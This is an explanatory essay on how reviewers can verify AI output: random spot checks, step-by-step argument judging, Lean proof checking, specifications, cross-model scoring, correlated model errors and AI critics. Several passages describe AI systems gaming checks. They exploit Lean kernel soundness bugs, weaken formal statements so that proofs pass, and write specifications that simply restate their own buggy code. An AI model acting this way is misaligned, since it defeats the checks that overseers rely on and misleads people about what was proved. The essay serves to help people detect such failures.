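Zhang and colleagues compare five rounds of Freivalds' test with multiplying two 20 by 20 grids directly. Their targets are to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. In their example, the five rounds meet both targets, with bounds of 3.3% and 91.1%. Direct multiplication misses the first target, at 6.2%, because they assume a person gets the longer calculation right only 93.8% of the time. Direct multiplication also meets both targets if they halve the mental load they assume for it.

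The comparison also overstates the risk of direct multiplication, since it counts every mistake as a possible false acceptance. Someone who makes a mistake while multiplying two large grids will rarely get the same wrong numbers as the AI, and is far more likely to reject a correct product. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they are comparing guarantees, which may differ from actual error rates.

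### When the error is in only one place

Now suppose the conference schedule has 50 requirements and violates one of them. The organiser checks requirements at random, never the same one twice. Each check covers a fiftieth of the list, so a 95% chance of finding the violation takes 48 checks, and the organiser might as well do all 50. The number falls quickly if there are more violations:

| Violated requirements out of 50 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
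| --- | --- |
| 1 | 48 |
| 5 | 22 |
| 10 | 12 |
| 25 | 5 |

If an honest review passes each check with probability 0.98, a good schedule has a 38% chance of passing all 48 checks. Zhang and colleagues' version needs even more checks, because the organiser may draw the same requirement twice. With 100 requirements and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, it takes 332 passes to reach the threshold for δ = 5%. If the organiser draws at random in one round in five and follows up suspicions in the others, it takes 1,663 passes.

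A few random checks are enough only when errors are widespread or when the test makes a single error affect many of the possible checks. An organiser who knew that any faulty schedule would have conflicts throughout could stop after five checks, but an AI good enough to be useful will more often leave a single conflict. A reviewer who recalculated individual entries of a 20 by 20 matrix product would need to check 380 of the 400 for a 95% chance of finding a single wrong one. In Freivalds' test, each random list combines about half the columns, so the same wrong entry affects half of all possible tests.

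Casting out nines is an older test of this kind for ordinary multiplication. To check that 47 × 38 = 1,786, the reviewer adds the digits of each number, repeating until a single digit remains. Both 47 and 38 give 2, and 2 × 2 is 4. The digits of 1,786 add up to 22 and then to 4, so the answer passes. The test catches any single wrong digit, unless a 0 and a 9 were swapped, but 1,876, with two digits transposed, also passes. Someone who wanted to deceive the reviewer could choose an error divisible by nine. McConnell and colleagues show that the reviewer can prevent this by comparing remainders after division by a randomly chosen prime number instead of nine.

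A reviewer can sometimes make an error show up in more tests by checking an earlier step of the work. The school's grade function gives a wrong letter only for averages such as 86.5 and 92.5, which fall just below certain grade boundaries, so random tests of the letters would rarely reveal the error. Suppose the developer instead makes up students with three whole-number scores each and checks their rounded averages. After the function drops the lowest score, the average of the other two ends in .5 about half the time, and Python rounds about half of those averages the wrong way. The error would show up in about one test in four, so 11 tests would give a 95% chance of finding it.

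Rearranging the work can also make it easier to check. Ten sessions in one room make 45 pairs that might overlap. If the AI lists the sessions by starting time, the organiser only has to compare each session with the next, and nine comparisons are enough to rule out any overlap. The organiser must also check that the list includes all ten sessions. The sorted list is in effect a witness, so the organiser no longer needs to sample. When a reviewer is deciding what to ask an AI system for, a better arrangement of the evidence may help more than another round of questions.

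### When each judge sees one step

Most arguments in ordinary language have no test like Freivalds'. Reviewers might still be able to break an argument into steps, have different people judge each step, and reject the argument if any step is bad. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought tried this with claims about film reviews.

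An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with a few subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the steps in this argument. Judges who had not read the review saw one step each and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The experts produced 49 arguments of about four steps each, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

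The method accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones when the researchers combined the judgements in the most favourable way, but they chose that way after seeing the data. Another reasonable way of combining them accepted 12 of the true claims and 9 of the false ones. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so the verdict depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' estimates.

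The nine false acceptances show why dividing up the work is risky. In eight of them, the judges overlooked missing evidence. One argument was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Each part looked fine, but nothing connected the excitement to the politics. The second expert couldn't show this with a quotation because the problem was something missing from the review.

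An organiser who draws the requirement about Lee's sessions is certain to see the conflict if they make the comparison correctly. Ought's judges had no such assurance, because an error could lie in the connection between steps or in a part of the review that nobody quoted. The experiment was exploratory, and Ought's own staff wrote the claims, so it can't show how well the method would work in general. Some of the errors came from steps that were still too complicated, and smaller steps might have helped. But splitting an argument into smaller steps also creates more places where a sound argument can fail.

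Zhang and colleagues' theorems take q, c and a as given, so someone still has to establish these numbers for each kind of work. For c, an average success rate isn't enough, because the bound has to hold even against an AI that gives accurate details in a form that makes mistakes likely, for instance by burying Lee's two sessions in a long table. Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out checks under those conditions.

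### Checks with and without an end

In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper about university mathematics, Osano (2026) distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. A bounded check confirms an answer with little effort and without reconstructing it. For example, a student who can't solve an equation can still substitute the AI's solution and see whether the two sides agree. An unbounded check has no such procedure. Osano argues that deciding whether an equation is the right model of a situation takes roughly the competence needed to do the work oneself, and often more, because a plausible mistake is harder to catch than to avoid.

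Suppose a fisheries manager asks an AI system how many fish a lake will hold in 30 years. There are 1,000 now, and the AI assumes continuous growth of 10% a year, which gives about 20,000. The manager can substitute the solution into the AI's equation and confirm that it fits. But if the lake can feed only 5,000 fish, growth will slow as the population approaches that limit. A model that allows for this gives about 4,200. After three years the two forecasts are still fairly close, at about 1,350 and 1,260, so the manager might not be able to tell from early counts which model is better.

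This example also suggests that Osano puts the point too strongly. The manager may be unable to solve either equation but still know that the lake can't feed 20,000 fish. Judging a model takes knowledge of the subject, which is sometimes different from the knowledge needed to build the model. A bounded check, such as asking what the forecast implies after 30 years, can also refute a model, although no bounded check can confirm one. If the model passes, the manager can't say how likely a bad model was to fail. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, there is no justified value of q below 1, so a pass adds nothing to the evidence.

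Strategic advice poses the same difficulty. A hospital that asks an AI system whether to open a second clinic can check the population figures, the building costs and the arithmetic, but it can't randomly sample the things that would make the clinic a mistake, because nobody has a complete list of them. The hospital won't see the result for years, and even then one clinic's success or failure will be weak evidence of whether the advice was good. People may also disagree about what the clinic is for. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements from their guarantees, along with claims about how a program behaves on every possible input.

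Whether a check is bounded or unbounded can change. Osano classes judging whether a proof step is valid as an unbounded check, and cites research in which undergraduates judged proofs more by their format and symbols than by their logic. If a proof is written in a formal language, a proof checker can now test every step mechanically, but a person still has to decide whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

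## What is left for people to check when a computer has checked the proof?

The idea behind proof checkers such as Lean goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert's definition of a proof, which Nesterov (2026) retells in *Can AI truly prove anything?* Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements in a symbolic language. Each statement is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". Checking such a list takes patience but no understanding of the subject.

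In practice, people and AI systems write proofs in a more convenient form. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k, so the two numbers can be written as a + a and b + b. To show that their sum is even, the proof must supply a k for it, and it supplies a + b. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and its kernel, the small part of the program that checks them, confirms that (a + a) + (b + b) equals (a + b) + (a + b). If the proof had supplied a + b + 1, the kernel would have rejected it.

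Once the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is a theorem, whether or not anyone has followed the argument. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts how, in November 2026, a check of this kind accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A mathematician had produced the proof with an AI system, and no human had yet written it out.

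Many of these proofs are too long for anyone to read. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and, according to Anthropic, took months to verify. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean version of 13 million lines, which its AI had generated in 11 days. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 16 working years to read it. Nobody has to read it to establish the theorem, but whether an unread proof gives people knowledge is a separate question.

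The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean, lists four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a result, particularly if an AI system wrote the code.

| Question | How to answer it | What a bad answer can mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Read the statement and the definitions it uses | The code proves something other than the claim |
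| Does the code compile? | Run it through Lean on a separate machine | The proof contains an error or is incomplete |
| Does the proof use only the standard axioms? | Have Lean list the axioms | The proof assumes something that nobody has proved |
| Does a second kernel agree? | Run the proof through an independent checker | The proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel |

Computers can do nearly all the work of answering the last three questions, but answering the first requires someone who knows what the theorem was supposed to be.

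### Statements that are false, too weak or conditional

The Xena post gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

The statement is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, since Lean only requires a statement to be meaningful, but no proof of it will compile.

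A mistake like this one does little harm, because whoever tries to prove the statement will get stuck. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can still be proved. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), which describes a method for auditing Lean proofs, uses the rule that √(ab) is at most (a + b)/2 for any two numbers that are zero or more. If an AI system adds the condition that both numbers must be at least 1, Lean will accept a proof, but the theorem no longer covers numbers such as 1/2. Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a statement. Its square root function returns 0 for negative numbers, so a formal statement may cover cases where the informal one makes no sense.

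A gap in an argument can also turn up as a condition in the theorem. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* describes an earlier paper, which argued that no 3 by 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. (In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same sum.) A reviewer thought that paper very unlikely to be correct, so its author rebuilt the argument in Lean. Lean accepted it, but only as a theorem of the form "if this hypothesis holds, there is no such square". The reviewer was right, because the paper's sixty pages contained no proof of the hypothesis. Formalising the argument located the gap, but someone who heard only that Lean had accepted the proof could easily have thought the original claim was proved.

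OpenAI's October 2026 release shows how often the code and the claim can differ. The company published 722 mathematics papers, and the Xena Project counts 290 that came with Lean code. (Its post also gives the share as "around 45%", but 290 of 722 is 40%.) In about 38 of the 290, roughly one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

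That leaves about 252 papers whose Lean code at least states the main result. The Xena post gives no reason to expect them to fail any of the four tests, but by mid-November nobody had systematically applied the tests to the release.

Smaller audits have also found proofs described as showing more than they do. Mickus and Petkevičius examined ten linked projects on a shared platform, all aimed at faster ways to multiply whole numbers. The platform marked five as proved, but only three of these established the full claim. The other two covered only special cases with fixed numbers. After the Xena post appeared, *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, applied the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

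### Why a statement can need thousands of lines

Someone who knows Lean can check a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute, because it uses only whole numbers, powers and inequality. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already defines all of these. Hales says it has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, and human experts have checked it carefully.

Other theorems concern things that Mathlib does not yet contain. Stating the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, requires a construction called the cycle class map, and the Xena post describes a formal statement of the conjecture that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A reader who skipped those lines would see the right terms in the final statement without knowing how they were defined. If the code defined "cycle class map" incorrectly, the statement would be about something other than the Hodge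 conjecture.

The same Xena post discusses the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the theorem lists all of them, including 26 exceptions that belong to no general family. The file with the formal statement draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600, or 2%, contain the definitions that matter. A person can ignore the rest because, as Mickus and Petkevičius explain, intermediate results that the kernel has accepted cannot change what the final statement means, however strange they are. But the post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups.

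According to the post, the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom proved it. This makes sense for mistakes that would make the theorem false. If the code defined one of the exceptional groups wrongly, for example, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and no proof would exist. But a proof wouldn't reveal mistakes that make the theorem weaker and easier to prove, such as a faulty definition that lets extra groups onto the list or a definition of "simple" that is too narrow.

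Definitions also outlast the theorem they were written for, because other people build on them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) generally welcome AI in formal mathematics but are deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They think a badly done effort would more likely than not do lasting damage.

Better tools can make the reading easier. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that shows each condition of a Lean theorem next to the assumption it represents in the paper, and marks conditions that the paper never mentions. An author can then check these conditions without reading any Lean proofs. When the system's developers ran it on one of their own papers, it proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two. Neither of the two was a main result, and no repair could preserve the original claim in either case.

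AI systems can also compare the formal and informal statements, but not yet well enough to replace a person. Mickus and Petkevičius cite an evaluation in which 17.9% of the statements that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash approved were weakened. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol approved no weakened statements, but it recognised only 52.4% of the results that the code did formalise.

### Compiling the code and trusting the checker

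Compiling a Lean project means having Lean process its files and check the proofs in them, which can be difficult for very large proofs. The Xena post describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's Fermat code on an ordinary machine, in an isolated environment because unfamiliar code might delete files. The machine quickly ran out of memory. The writer declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* adds that the build has to include the file containing the main theorem. Otherwise the project can compile without errors even though Lean has never checked the proof of that theorem.

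A proof can also pass Lean's check by assuming the hard part. Users can declare any statement as an axiom, or write "sorry" where a proof should go. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and the list should contain only the three standard ones. Those rest on slightly more than ordinary mathematics does. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) explain in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's logic is free of contradictions exactly if the usual axioms of set theory are still free of them after adding the assumption that infinitely many sets of a certain enormous size exist.

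The kernel could still be wrong. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The kernel accepted the disproof because of a bug in how it handled certain complicated definitions. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report, according to their August postmortem, as quoted on the discussion site Tildes. According to Lutra Security's record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-72844*, the false proof needed no extra axioms, so listing the axioms would not have exposed it.

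The disproof also passed nanoda, a separate reimplementation of the kernel. Lean's *Language Reference* (2026) explains that nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. Lean's developers later fixed another kernel bug. Their release notes describe a false proof that exploited this bug and that nanoda also accepted, though the developers believe a third checker, lean4lean, would have rejected it.

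An honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger a bug like Kumar's, because exploiting it requires running specially written code inside Lean. An AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept is more likely to do so. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, expects more such cases because, in words quoted by the security mailing list Openwall (2026), AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs". Some bugs are also outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a short, nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a fault in how it cut up text.

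A program called comparator blocks many of these routes. A person writes the statement in one file, leaving the proof blank, and the AI system supplies its proof in another, so it can't quietly change the statement. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, comparator takes the theorem's name and a list of permitted axioms, and can run nanoda as well as Lean's own kernel. Kumar's bug worked even through comparator, which is a good reason to run nanoda too. Two kernels protect very well against accidental errors, which would have to hit a flaw in both. They protect less well against a deliberate search for flaws, but each extra checker makes that search harder. After a kernel is fixed, people can rerun old proofs through it, which takes computing time but no reading.

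### A proved theorem next to an unchecked argument

AI companies often publish a formal proof together with a paper that explains the argument in ordinary mathematical language. Lean may have checked the formal proof but not the paper, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*.

Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, while the correct value is 1. They asked for a Lean version of the argument, and ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean accepted this proof, so the theorem holds, but the written proof is still wrong.

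An AI system can depart from the original reasoning because it succeeds by producing any proof that Lean accepts. It can revise its attempt until one works, and it isn't rewarded for keeping that reasoning. If the original reasoning is wrong, the system has to abandon it.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. One estimate in OpenAI's paper requires the input function to have four more derivatives than the output, meaning that it must be smoother. The corresponding estimates in the Lean code require five more. The paper's intermediate result is therefore stronger than the one Lean checked. The paper and the code also use different methods to bound the effect of pressure, and the resulting bounds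 differ.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The paper still needs the same peer review as any other. This does not matter to someone who only wants to use the theorem, but a mathematician who reuses the paper's four-derivative estimate, or a student who learns the argument from the paper, is relying on something that Lean has not confirmed. The formal proof is a complete justification, but hardly anyone can read it, so most people who want to understand why the theorem is true will rely on a paper that may contain errors.

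They also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can do this for all programs. But the result only concerns methods that would have to work for every possible text. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, and mathematicians can likewise compare a particular paper with its Lean code, although Bastounis and colleagues found this very time-consuming.

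The comparison is easier when the formal proof follows the written one step by step. *FaithSieve* (2026) points out that if a paper derives b from a and then c from b, proving that a implies c confirms neither step. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) therefore proposes splitting the written argument into segments and formalising each one, so that a gap in the reasoning shows up where it occurs.

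Authors can also say plainly what Lean has checked. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), written with extensive AI help, claims a Lean proof for every numbered step of its own argument. It names the few results from other papers that it also formalised, assumes the rest, and lists where the formal statements differ from the text. Its author reports personally checking the main Lean definitions and statements.

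### Programs that meet the wrong specification

The same methods can prove that a program meets a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program should do. Often there is no agreed informal version to compare the specification with.

In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Writing a specification for each library would have been a lot of work, so the project took the specifications from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project. These tests use small programs, called harnesses, that feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs and check for crashes. Claude proved the result for all inputs up to a set size, whereas a test covers only the inputs that have been tried.

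The exact property in *Pre-QED* (2026) is that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally, without memory errors and without failing any check written into the harness. The proofs, written in Rocq, another proof checker, are usually about 600,000 lines long. People hardly need to review them, but they have to trust Rocq, the computer it runs on, and the project's model of the processor and operating system. The work also revealed hundreds of previously unnoticed bugs, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026).

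The proofs leave a good deal unchecked. They apply to 239 particular entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), so they don't cover parts of a library that no harness uses. They concern programs that do one thing at a time and are compiled for one type of chip, RISC-V. A program can also finish normally with the wrong answer unless the harness checks the results. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such logic bugs as hard to find because they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

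The school's grade function has one bug of each kind, the crash and the rounding error. Whether a proof would reveal them depends on the specification:

| Specification | Student with one score | Average of 92.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The function never crashes, for any list of one or more scores | No proof exists, so the bug comes to light | The bug survives |
| For two or more scores, the grade matches the average as Python rounds it | Not covered | The bug survives, and the proof endorses the wrong grade |
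| For two or more scores, the grade matches the average with halves rounded up | Not covered | No proof exists, so the bug comes to light |

The specification in the second row is the most misleading because it looks like a full account of what the function should do. An AI system could easily produce it by describing the code it had just written, and the proof would then show only that the code matches that description.

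Some harnesses do check results. A common one compresses a file, decompresses it, and confirms that the original comes back. This check is useful, but a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would also pass it. A fuller specification can rule this out. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for zlib, a widely used compression format.

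An article on the blog kirancodes.me describes a separate zlib program with a Lean proof that decompression exactly reverses compression for any data under one gigabyte. Its author had a Claude agent search the program for bugs over a weekend, with over 105 million test runs. The agent found two, neither of which made the theorem about compression false. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the article places both outside what the proofs covered. One could make the program stop responding and was in a part for which nobody had written a specification. The other was in the ordinary software that Lean programs need to run.

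Customers may not know what has been verified and what has only been assumed. In February 2026, *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* described five vulnerabilities that Symbolic Software had reported in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that specialises in formal verification. Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the company always explains to customers what it has verified and what it assumes, but also announced that it had begun revising its documentation to make this clearer.

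Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI systems make proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing what to prove. They work for a company that sells help with this, but the grade function example supports their claim. A registrar who can't read Python knows that halves round up and that a transfer student may have only one score. Someone still has to make sure that the formal specification includes both.

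## Can other AI systems show a reviewer where the errors are?

The registrar knows which two cases to ask about, but most reviewers have to work out for themselves where a piece of work is likely to be wrong. When a person did the work, visible flaws often help. A trainee accountant who doesn't understand a client's lease may write a vague note about it or leave a figure that doesn't add up, and an experienced reviewer will start there. Such flaws were never a fully reliable guide, because people can also write fluently about things they have misunderstood. But an AI system that misreads the lease will usually describe it as fluently as the rest of the accounts. In *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, an opinion article for accountants, Farrell (2026) argues that the areas needing scrutiny are harder to find because AI output "looks excellent everywhere".

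*Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that some UK business leaders use one AI system to fact-check another. In the survey it describes, by the research company GWI, 56% of respondents had made a major decision based on AI output that later turned out to be wrong or misleading.

### Comparing one model with another

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next pieces of text, so the simplest warning sign of an error is a low probability for the model's own answer. This works when the model spreads its probabilities over many answers, but it fails when the model gives a wrong answer a high probability. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses a second model's probabilities instead.

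The second model processes the question and the first model's answer without writing anything. Its probabilities show how likely it would have been to write each piece of that answer. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 (it was 1941), and the second model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave "1942" a low probability. For an answer of T pieces with probabilities p₁ to p_T, Gorbett and Jana calculate a score called cross-model perplexity:

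exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T).

If the answer is a single piece, the score is 1/p, where p is its probability. A probability of one half gives a score of 2, and 1 in 100 gives 100. A higher score means the answer is more suspect.

Gorbett and Jana evaluate such scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's uncertainty about its own answers.

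An AUROC of 0.73 is helpful but far from perfect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty and a reviewer has time to read 200. A random 200 would include about 10 of the faulty outputs. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the 200 highest-scoring outputs would include about 15 faulty ones at an AUROC of 0.59 and about 24 at 0.73. The reviewer would still have to recognise the errors in those outputs, because the scores come without explanations.

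The second model didn't need to be better than the first on MMLU. The difference in accuracy between the two models barely correlated with the AUROC (0.12), and the highest AUROCs came from pairs of similar size from different developers' model families. When Qwen-7B scored the answers of OLMo-7B, the AUROC was 0.896, although OLMo's own uncertainty was no better than chance, at 0.503. Gorbett and Jana's explanation is that models with different training make different confident mistakes.

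Using a second model to find errors fails when both models lack the same knowledge. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, a more accurate second model helped. But Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B were almost equally accurate, and when Qwen scored Mistral's answers, the AUROC was 0.42, meaning Qwen tended to rate wrong answers as less suspect than right ones. Mistral's own uncertainty gave an AUROC of 0.847.

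Few reviewers can access a model's probabilities, but anyone can ask a second model a question, and how they ask seems to matter a great deal. In pairs where the second model was clearly more accurate, asking it directly whether the first model's answer was right worked barely better than chance on MMLU (0.518). Having it answer the question from scratch and comparing the two answers worked much better (0.756 on MMLU and 0.898 on school mathematics problems). This takes more computing than scoring an existing answer, and some of the success on the mathematics problems probably came from the second model being good at mathematics.

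These models had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the failure of direct questions may not carry over to the best models. The answers were also short, whereas a reviewer with a forty-page report would first have to split it into claims that two models can disagree about. Cross-model perplexity can also penalise a correct answer for an unusual phrase.

### A traffic light for physicians

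*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial that Qazi and colleagues posted in June 2026, tested whether ratings from several models help people resist bad advice. As in the group's earlier trial, physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. The new trial had 72 physicians and used ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light.

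Under the trial's registered design, three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 80% and the ratings were 90%, 85% and 50%, the average would be 75% and the light would be red. Only two of the three raters are independent of the recommendation, because GPT-5.1 comes from the same company as ChatGPT and is probably the model that made the recommendation.

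The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), though the interval is wide and the true benefit could be very small. Three of the six recommendations were sound, so if the cues made no difference to those cases, the gain on the other three would be about 15 points. Every physician in the treatment group saw both cues, so the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, a general reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Adding a third group that saw only the benchmark figure would show how much of the benefit comes from the reminder, which would be much easier to provide.

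I would expect the lights to work less well on ordinary errors than on these ones.

The researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations themselves, so there was no particular reason to expect the rating models to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, other models may tend to make it too, and would then rate the recommendation highly.

### When models make the same mistake

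Suppose three models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 100 wrong. In the first column below, their mistakes are independent. In the second, all three get the same 60 questions wrong, and each model makes its other 40 mistakes independently.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent mistakes | 60 shared mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers from each model | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong answers from a majority vote of three | 28 | 65 |
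| Wrong answers from a majority vote of fifteen such models | 0 | 60 |
| Questions on which the three models disagree | 270 | 115 |
| The first model's wrong answers among those questions | 99 | 40 |

If the models' mistakes were independent, a reviewer who checked every disagreement would see 99 of the first model's 100 errors. The reviewer would see only 40 if the models shared mistakes, because the other 60 would be among the 885 questions on which all three models agree. Adding models would remove the few other errors from the majority vote, but not those 60.

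*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. If each of N models is right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between two models being right, the variance of the share of models that are right is

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

When ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. Otherwise it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. In the second column of the table, ρ is about 0.57, so fifteen models reduce the variance only as much as about 1.7 independent ones would.

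Real models share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a reviewer who didn't know the law couldn't tell which one.

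Models may share more errors as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities grew. Both studies are more than a year old, but the trend they describe is a reason not to assume that newer models are safer to combine. Choosing models from different companies should help somewhat, as it did in Gorbett and Jana's experiments.

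An organisation can also measure how often its models make errors on the same cases and set its voting rules to match. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, and used it to choose how many votes to require when false acceptances and false rejections are not equally harmful. The method requires a set of cases with known answers, and it can't expose an error that every model makes.

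### What AI critics find and what they invent

An AI critic writes out its objections, which gives the reviewer more information than a score or a vote. The critic does not have to be trustworthy, as long as its objections are specific enough to check, such as an objection that an average of 92.5 was given the wrong grade.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise code that other models had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also invented bugs, which could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Teams of a contractor and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer invented ones, so the person helped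 mainly by filtering out false objections.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI critics by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting important information. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, all the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the improvement came from using different systems. Another AI model decided which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions.

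All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration (a plan for the study, filed in advance). Without these, readers can't tell whether the authors tried many analyses and reported only those that worked. Human reviewers also find it hard to notice what is missing, so adding an AI critic may not help them catch omissions.

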